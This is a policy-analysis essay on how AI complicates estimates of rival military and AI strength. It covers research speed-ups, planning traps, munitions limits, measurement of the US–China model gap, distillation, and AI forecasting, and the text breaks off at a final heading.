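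The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and it looks high for this field. As with the planning cycle, a research project can go ten times faster only if the work AI can't speed up takes no more than a tenth of the original time, and people still have to build undersea sensors and test them at sea. But the argument doesn't need a tenfold speed-up. If progress merely doubled in speed from 2030, sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2080 by 2055, when the submarines would still have 25 years of service left. Faster research wouldn't change the physical limits on detection, so even those sensors might not find submarines reliably.

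Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe the general problem in terms of two clocks. One marks the pace at which a country develops its own defences, and the other the pace of the science that gives its rivals their options. Defence planners have relied on the two staying in step. The paper gives three examples of forecasts that AI would have upset by about 2023:

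| Field | Earlier rate of progress | What AI achieved | When the earlier rate would have got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016 | Predictions nearly indistinguishable from experimental measurements | 2070s |
| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | A 45,000-fold speed-up | 2045 |
| New materials | About 2,500 stable compounds a year | Nearly 400,000 compounds | After 160 years |

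The protein example is the strongest, because laboratories can compare the predictions with real proteins. The weather comparison is less fair, because it sets a new method against faster hardware alone, and a new method can beat a hardware trend without any AI. The new compounds are computer predictions, and somebody still has to make them and find a use for them before they improve a missile or a tank. The examples are also selected successes, and a fair sample of scientific fields would include many where AI had changed little. Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent.

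The Los Alamos paper's more original point is that a country can no longer use its own research as a guide to a rival's. When every country relied on human scientists with similar training, American scientists could judge what others might discover by what they could discover themselves. AI agents may search in directions no human team would bother to try, because each attempt takes so few resources.

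The paper's example is finding a way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. Six mathematicians who each earn $20,000 a month cost $1.44 million a year, and a very efficient team might produce one promising approach in that time. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300, each attempt would cost 30 cents. The agents would cost less per expected success even if each attempt were four million times less likely to succeed than the team's.

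This works only where a computer can check an answer quickly, as it can with factoring, and even a million cheap attempts might all fail for the same reason. But an outsider would struggle to tell how many attempts a rival had made or whether one had worked. Large human research programmes are easier to observe because they hire people, build test sites and send scientists to conferences. Pruet and colleagues think a discovery inside a small data centre might be essentially impossible to see from outside. There is some precedent for secret mathematics, since British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much online security, and kept it to itself for years.

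Experts disagree even about whether AI will speed up science. The OpenAI paper quotes the chief executive of Microsoft, whose goal is to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. It also quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer. There is better evidence for a speed-up, but there are few measurements of its size, and a planner who has to choose a submarine design today can't wait for more.

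### Traps that only one side can see

Better planning can also make a rival's apparent weakness misleading. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of decisions ahead that a system can reliably evaluate, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information. (This differs from METR's time horizon, which measures task length.) Some moves look good at first but turn out badly several moves later. The trap depth is how far ahead a planner has to look to see the damage.

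Suppose an army decides to capture a lightly defended port. It succeeds, and the defender retreats inland. The army starts bringing supplies through the port instead of along a slow road, and the defender retreats again. The army follows until it is too far away for the road to supply it. The defender then mines the harbour.

The trap depth here is six moves. A staff that looks five moves ahead sees captured ground and a better supply route, but not that the army will run out of fuel on the sixth move. Improving the attacker's planning from two moves to five therefore makes no difference, while one more move lets it avoid the trap. This is why the paper predicts that a force's capabilities will jump even when its software improves steadily.

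An outside analyst who compared the two armies after the fifth move would probably report that the attacker was winning. The analyst's count of troops and territory would be correct, but the analyst could not tell from it whether the defender had blundered or planned the retreat.

A side that expects its opponent to plan only a short way ahead also has a reason to set many traps. If a trap gains ten units when it works and loses one when the opponent avoids it, setting traps is worthwhile as long as the opponent falls for more than one in eleven. AI could make such traps easier to design.

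There is some evidence from chess that traps are common. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) defines a "soft trap" as a position, reached by a wrong move, from which the opponent can secure a significant advantage within a given number of moves. The paper compares a search that looked two moves ahead with one that looked eight ahead, counting each player's moves separately. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, the two searches gave significantly different values for the best move in at least one position.

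In one example, Black's king is in check, and the two-move search moves it to the corner. White then pushes a pawn that traps Black's rook. Black can delay for two moves but has to give up at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. The eight-move search advances a pawn instead, which stops the attack.

Unlike chess players, commanders can't see the whole situation. If each predicted move had a 90 per cent chance of being right, a six-move forecast would be entirely right 53 per cent of the time, and a ten-move forecast 35 per cent. With ten plausible options at every move, each extra move also multiplies the possibilities by ten, so looking two moves further ahead takes a hundred times the computing power.

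Programs that save effort by concentrating on promising lines of play may miss traps. Ramanujan and colleagues tested a method of this kind on chess after it had done very well at the board game Go. Even after 50,000 rounds of search, it was only about as strong as a program that examined every line two moves deep. Searching deeper can also lead to worse decisions, a problem called *lookahead pathology*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) presents a family of artificial games where this happens under a wide range of conditions. An analyst therefore cannot reduce a rival's planning depth to a single number and compare it with another side's.

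Armies can also survive traps they fail to foresee. The attacker in the port example could keep the road open and hold some fuel in reserve, as cautious commanders do. Trap depth explains well how a small planning advantage could have a large effect, but the OpenAI paper gives no measurements of it in real operations. Of the reasons to distrust an estimate, trap depth is the most speculative.

### Physical limits still bind

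Even a perfectly planned missile strike is limited by the number of missiles available. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 38-day air war against Iran, or about 26 a day. It has recently made fewer than 200 a year, or about one every two days, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The Navy has asked for 785 more in its 2027 budget, but the first will not arrive until March 2030. If better planning had allowed the Navy to fire 46 per cent faster, the same missiles would have lasted 26 days instead of 38.

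The size of these stocks is secret, but outsiders can estimate it. CSIS did so using public budget documents, which give production rates and the delay between an order and its delivery. Chinese analysts can read the same documents and be fairly confident that the United States won't have those 785 missiles in 2029, whatever software it installs. Raytheon, which makes the Tomahawk, aims to be able to produce more than 1,000 a year, but new capacity requires workers, tools and parts, and does not by itself mean more missiles.

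Defensive missiles are scarcer. After fighting with Iran resumed, the United States had fewer than 1,000 interceptors for its Patriot system and about 250 for THAAD, which shoots down ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. THAAD production was 96 interceptors a year. In November, Park (2026) reported in *Munition Inventories* that some American stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

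Fuel and terrain constrain a force in the same way. In 2022, better planning software might have helped Russian staff see that the route north of Kyiv was a poor choice, but forest and standing water would still have kept any columns that took it on the roads.

The fullest case for modest change is *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay by the political scientist Alex Weisiger for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Weisiger accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, would bring military advantages. But he argues that people can easily overstate them, including the advantage of getting AGI first.

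He argues that even a perfect planner will sometimes lose, because opponents in a war learn to be unpredictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that French and British generals might have seen through quickly enough to encircle the attackers. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. On a modern battlefield, massed forces risk being destroyed, and "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense".

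The advantage from speed is also limited. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jammers and simple nets. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a clear advantage to become the other side's main target, so a force using AGI would need constant replacements. The rate of resupply would then limit what it could do. He also thinks many of the benefits of speed will arrive well before AGI, which would leave the first country to build AGI with less to gain.

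This argument is persuasive about battles between well-armed opponents, where the missile figures support it, but less persuasive about research. Weisiger grants that nobody can predict what new weapons an AGI might invent, and he bases his expectation that they would meet similar limits on past wars. Rendall and colleagues report a more general version of the sceptics' point, that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. Those steps would delay a new submarine detector much more than a new way to break codes.

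Weisiger's argument is also mainly about the size of the advantage, but even a modest advantage can ruin an estimate. When two air forces look equal, an unseen 46 per cent difference in tempo may decide which is stronger. Physical limits make the largest errors less likely but don't rule out moderate ones. Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defences even stronger, so an analyst who adjusted only for better attacks could overrate an attacking rival's chances. Adding a large allowance for every rumoured software advance would repeat the mistake of the missile gap, when analysts treated a lack of evidence as a reason to keep their numbers high.

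AI could even make some counts more useful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports RAND's view that cheaper and better uncrewed systems may favour "affordable mass" and the industrial powers that can produce it, although sophisticated weapons will still have a role. If that is right, counting a rival's factories, which are hard to hide, would give a better estimate of its strength than it does now.

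But counts depend on sensors, which AI could help to fool. In 2019 War on the Rocks published a warning about "fog of war machines", automated systems that plan deception. They might, for example, add signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic so that an enemy could not learn to tell real signals from false ones. Fooling one sensor for a day is much easier than faking a shipyard for years, so long-term counts should be more reliable than estimates of where forces are now.

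### Which parts of an estimate go stale

The parts of an estimate that depend on software or unpublished research can go out of date very quickly, while those that depend on construction do so slowly. The timings below are rough judgements.

| Part of the estimate | What changes it | Time it can take to go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and distance | Almost nothing | Decades |
| Ships, launchers and factories | Construction | Years |
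| Missiles in stock | Production and use | Years in peacetime, weeks in a war |
| Skill at using AI | Training and practice | Months |
| Quality of planning software | An update or more computing power | Days |
| Unpublished research | A discovery | No warning |

An accurate count of a rival's weapons still helps, because it shows the most the rival could do with them. If each interceptor can destroy at most one missile, a rival with 250 interceptors can't stop 300 missiles, however good its software. If its crews fire two interceptors at each incoming missile to be safe, they can engage only 125. Software that showed them when one was enough could bring that number closer to 250. A country that knew the exact size of the rival's stock could still be wrong by a factor of two about how many missiles it needed to get through the defense.

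## How well can a rival's AI be measured today?

American analysts can test Chinese AI much more directly than they could test a Soviet missile. China's leading laboratories publish many of their models as open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. American evaluators can therefore give China's best public model the same tests as its American competitors. Even so, estimates published in 2026 put China from a couple of weeks to nine months behind the United States. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress towards the most capable models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

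### The estimates of 2026

Evaluators usually state a capability gap as the number of months since the leader first reached the follower's current level. In April, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, made by a Beijing company, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier at hacking.

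Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average predates the Chinese releases of 2026. Epoch AI found a lag of only four months in early 2026, but that figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of which country made them.

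Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 per cent on a public leaderboard. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent. By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

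| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Top models on a public leaderboard | 2.7% |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6% |
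| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

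p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, which for V4 Pro were hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

It then puts the abilities on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

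To calculate the lag in months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws one straight line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points. The American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points represents about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters far more than this margin. V4 Pro was about as good as American models only two months old on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure.

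A single ability score also hides differences between fields. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one test of school mathematics, by 97 per cent to 92, but lost by 44 to 60 at rewriting programs in another programming language. An analyst who cared mainly about hacking would weight the fields differently and get a different estimate of the gap in months.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. They can also tune models for particular tests, a practice that *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls "benchmaxxing". Either would make a model look better than it is. Evaluators can guard against this with a held-out test, whose questions they keep private.

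CAISI gave V4 Pro two held-out tests. One consists of reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which only a few outsiders may have seen. The other is CAISI's own PortBench, which contains the program-rewriting tasks. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 34 percentage points on PortBench but by only seven on a well-known public test of software repair.

The public software test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones, so V4 Pro could have done well on it without having seen it in advance. The model trailed by 39 points on a set of hacking problems that was also public. Held-out tests rule out scores inflated by seeing the questions early, but a low score on them doesn't prove that a developer cheated on public tests.

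Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News that called the DeepSeek evaluation "a hit piece" and objected to the choice of held-out tests. The complaint deserves to be taken seriously because outsiders can't rerun a secret test, so they can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, a badly written question, or a scoring error. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China and might welcome a low score for DeepSeek.

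As precautions, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which suggests that it had set the model up properly, and used reasoning puzzles written by another organisation. But publishing the PortBench questions would let developers train on them, so CAISI can't fully satisfy its critics without ruining the test. A reviewer could inspect the questions in confidence, though it is hard to think of one that both the US and Chinese governments would trust.

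### Why months and percentages disagree

The same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in test scores, depending on how much the leader improved in that time. Suppose the best American model scored 80 per cent on a test in January, 88 in May and 92 in September. A Chinese model that scores 88 in September matches the American score from May, so it is four months behind, and its score is about 4 per cent lower. Suppose the American scores on a harder test were 10, 30 and 60 per cent in the same months. A Chinese model that scores 30 in September is also four months behind, but its score is half the American one.

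The measured gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, depends on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 1 per cent lower on a public mathematics test and 48 per cent lower on PortBench. Both models got nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it could show little difference between them. Small details of how a test is run also affect scores. When CAISI left out a set of answering instructions that the developer had supplied, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent, about as much as the whole gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported.

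Some percentage gaps depend on where the scale starts. Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 1,769 on a test of office work against 1,849 for Claude Opus 5, a gap it gives as about 4 per cent. If every score were 1,000 points lower, the same 80-point difference would be over 9 per cent. If these ratings work like chess ratings, as their size suggests, the American model would win about 61 per cent of direct comparisons, which is a more useful measure. Stanford's 2.7 per cent gap, on a leaderboard with scores near 1,500, would mean a win rate of about 56 per cent.

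Lags measured in months can also be sensitive to small differences in score, because the leading score rises in jumps. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the next big step was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, at 153.5. Two Chinese models came out in April 2026. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, about level with GPT-5, so it was eight months behind. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a level the leaders had first passed in November, so it was five months behind. A difference of 1.7 points, smaller than the margin of error on either score, changed the lag by three months. CAISI's straight lines smooth out jumps like these.

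A lag that stays constant in months can also mean a growing difference in ability if progress speeds up. If AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can handle, double every seven months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks about 45 per cent as long as the leader's. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, a model five months behind can handle tasks only about 38 per cent as long. China's lag could therefore shrink in months while its models fall further behind in ability. The difference in ability probably matters more to a general or an investor than the lag in months.

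### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

Few people had heard of DeepSeek at the start of 2025. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and investors valued American technology companies on the assumption that leading AI would require enormous spending on these chips.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind only the previous September. DeepSeek had also said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. A week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss in value of American technology shares at $1 trillion.

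DeepSeek's models fared worse in later tests. CAISI concluded in 2025 that they lagged American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In a table CAISI published that December, R1 nearly matches GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge, with 87.5 per cent against 89.8, but it scores 25.4 against 63.0 on software repair and 16.7 against 73.5 on one set of hacking problems.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because GPT-5 came out more than six months later. A better comparison is with OpenAI models from closer to R1's release. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.3, close to the 141.0 of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model released 11 days after it. But R1 was well behind o3, which scored 146.8. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 appeared, though it didn't release the model until April.

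The shock was partly about the price and who had built the model. Gul writes that the United States has three leading AI companies, while China has dozens, and the group keeps changing. An analyst who watches only last year's leading Chinese companies may miss the next one.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

By the summer of 2026, American AI executives and officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, and it cost 40 per cent less.

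Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese AI lagged American AI by six to eight months. The release jolted Silicon Valley, and Axios described it as a threat to the prices American laboratories could charge and to the valuations based on their lead. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

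A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. In a second test, with 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, while the best models managed it for 20 of the flaws.

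These results suggest that K3 had not caught up, but they don't show that it was eight months behind. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, and CAISI had already matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of an American model released in February. If that match was right, K3 was at most about five months behind in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a consistent estimate from UK AISI, that open models trail by four to seven months at hacking, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) had also highlighted the British finding that the gap was shrinking.

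K3's hacking score comes from a single benchmark, so its margin of error is wide. Still, the old estimate of six to 12 months looks too long for the summer of 2026, and a couple of weeks looks right only for certain kinds of work. Anyone who looked only at Arena's rankings would have overrated K3 as a weapon.

### The autumn's dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later, according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. American researchers soon described the new model's hacking ability in quite different ways.

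Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's researchers sounded more alarmed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before and restricted because of its hacking ability. They wrote that both models are strong at building complete attacks on their own.

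In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee cited this comparison and concluded that the United States can no longer assume it has a safe six-month lead in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

Barry's figure, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often. The security firm Irregular found something like this. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, but still trailed the leading models.

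The committee judged the size of the American lead using evidence mainly about whether a freely available model can carry out a cyberattack at all. That question matters most to a bank that might be attacked, but the success rate matters more for estimating who is ahead.

### Models that stay inside companies

All of these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside a company can use. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that both American companies very likely have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot. If an American laboratory held each model for four months before release and a Chinese one held each for a week, a public gap of seven months would mean a real gap of nearly 11.

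The November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. If the companies did so, public tests would show China catching up even while the American lead grew.

Some outsiders are allowed to see an AI company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used such data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, but the redactions mean that a Chinese analyst or an American voter has to take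 much of METR's conclusion on trust.

METR concluded in its November study of AI time horizons that measuring AI is getting harder, even with full access. To test a model that completes 27-hour tasks, an evaluator needs tasks that take a skilled person several days, and must find people willing to do them for comparison. At the current pace of AI development, the model may have a successor before the evaluator finishes.

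American analysts don't know what China keeps back, so they can't estimate the real gap by adding a few months to the public one. A Chinese military laboratory would have no reason to publish its best model. The House committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would take away the main advantage today's analysts have over those of 1960.

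### Capability copied from a rival

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model millions of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which can take far less computing power than training a model in the same skills from scratch. Axios reported in July that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has made the same accusation against Moonshot. The House committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers.

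Benchmarks can't show whether a laboratory developed a skill itself or copied it from a rival's model. The difference matters little when estimating what a Chinese model can do today, since a copied ability to find software flaws is as dangerous as an original one, but it matters a lot when forecasting. A laboratory that learns mostly from its rival's outputs will tend to stay a few months behind and will struggle to overtake it. If the rival blocks the copying or stops releasing its best models, the follower may slow down. Ahmed lists a crackdown on this copying, known as distillation, among the reasons Chinese models might fall further behind.

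It isn't clear how much of China's progress depends on copying. The House committee attributes much of the apparent progress to it, though some of the committee's evidence came from Moonshot's competitors. Interconnects puts more weight on other factors, such as how quickly Chinese laboratories release what they have.

The Decoder suggests that K3's weak hacking scores support the accusation. A copied model might well be strong at everyday coding and weak at hacking, because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves little to copy. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows after American companies close the fraudulent accounts.

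### Computing power and military use

CAISI ran V4 Pro on advanced Nvidia chips and gave every model the same budget for each task. This compares models fairly but doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country could run. If two countries had identical models but one had ten times as many suitable chips, that country could search for ten times as many software flaws at once, or try ten times as many research ideas.

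A model's score is also a poor guide to how much computing power its developer has. Epoch AI gives 147.4 to Grok 4, from the American company xAI, and 145.1 to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for Grok 4, the American model took about 120 times as much computing to train. Moonshot may be very efficient, or it may have used other companies' models to help train its own. Either way, an analyst who estimated Moonshot's chips from its model's score would be far off. Smuggling makes direct counts of chips unreliable too. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks.

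No benchmark measures whether an armed force has put a model to use. An army whose country's laboratories are eight months ahead would still be using models a month behind its rival's if it took a year to install a new model and its rival took three months. Open-weight models complicate the comparison further, because the United States, Iran or anyone else can download the same Chinese model on the day of its release.

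## Could AI make forecasts about rivals better?

AI makes a rival's strength harder to measure, but it also gives analysts a new way to estimate it. Specialised AI systems now forecast world events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, in minutes or hours rather than the weeks a team of people might need. If that skill extended to questions about a rival's plans and weapons, governments might misjudge each other less badly than they did in 1960 or 2022.

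### AI against the best human forecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political experts and found that the experts did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group who were reliably good at forecasting and called them superforecasters. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a test that scores people and AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

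The scoring starts from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). ForecastBench converts this to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

On the ForecastBench test, someone who always says 50 per cent scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Two years earlier, *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, found that superforecasters beat the best language model on 200 questions by far more than luck could explain.

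The Forecasting Research Institute made the claim of parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The institute therefore has to adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without the teams in which they do best. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but its objection is fair.

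Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem because ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
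| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. As a team, the professionals had a lead so small that luck could easily have produced it.

The bots do well largely because they can read so much. De Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week's worth of a human forecaster's research in half an hour. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read official results in Amharic to answer a question about an Ethiopian election. An intelligence agency with such a system could update thousands of forecasts every day.

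### How close the questions are to intelligence work

Half of a ForecastBench score comes from questions that software generates from existing data, such as share prices and records of armed clashes. The other half comes from questions on prediction platforms, including one run by RAND. Some of these resemble those an intelligence analyst might face, such as Harford's example of whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

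However, the platform questions come with a crowd forecast or market price, and AI systems can rely on it. Good Judgment cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 received the market forecasts and copied 26 of 122 exactly. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they were given. Matching a good market is useful where one exists, but there is no market for questions such as how many missiles are in a secret depot.

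The answers to contest questions also become public, often within months, but the CIA waited years to learn how many launchers the Soviet Union had in 1960. Without answers, forecasters can't learn from their mistakes, and the agency can't tell whether to trust them.

Deterrence raises a further difficulty because it depends on conditional questions, such as whether a rival would back down if a government sent a fleet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers in the field told Alexander that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

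Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to send fleets when an attack already looks likely, so attacks might be more common after a fleet sails even if fleets deter them. To isolate the fleet's effect, a forecaster has to consider what else was going on. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast one at a time but manageable for software. The institute is studying this with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows, which is impossible in a real crisis.

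### Inferring secrets from public traces

Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets from technological ones. A social secret is a fact about the human world, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. A technological secret is knowledge about the physical world, such as a way to break a code. They suggest that in the extreme case, AI could approximate what leaders said in private without a spy or leak, because people behave predictably.

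AI could improve forecasts about rivals by combining many weak clues. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival is preparing an attack at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Software then finds five clues in public data, such as cancelled leave, extra trains and a blood drive, each twice as likely if an attack is coming. If the clues are independent, each one doubles the odds, which rise to 32 to 19, or a 63 per cent chance. But if all five come from one large military exercise, they provide little more evidence than one clue, and the chance is only about 10 per cent. An accurate estimate requires knowing how the clues are related, which is often the hardest thing to learn about a secretive country.

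Guesses about a rival's technological secrets are easier to check than guesses about its plans or private discussions. If an AI finds a way to break a code, an analyst can test the method, but there is no such test for a guess about a cabinet meeting. A government can also change its war plan once it suspects that outsiders have guessed it, but it can't change the laws of physics that its technology depends on. Still, finding a technique shows only that a rival could have found it too. It doesn't show whether the rival has the technique or how many weapons it has built with it.

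Rivals can use the same methods against the United States. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that AI was a "massive opportunity and massive risk", because American forces have habits that could help an enemy find them.

### A simulation that rivals share

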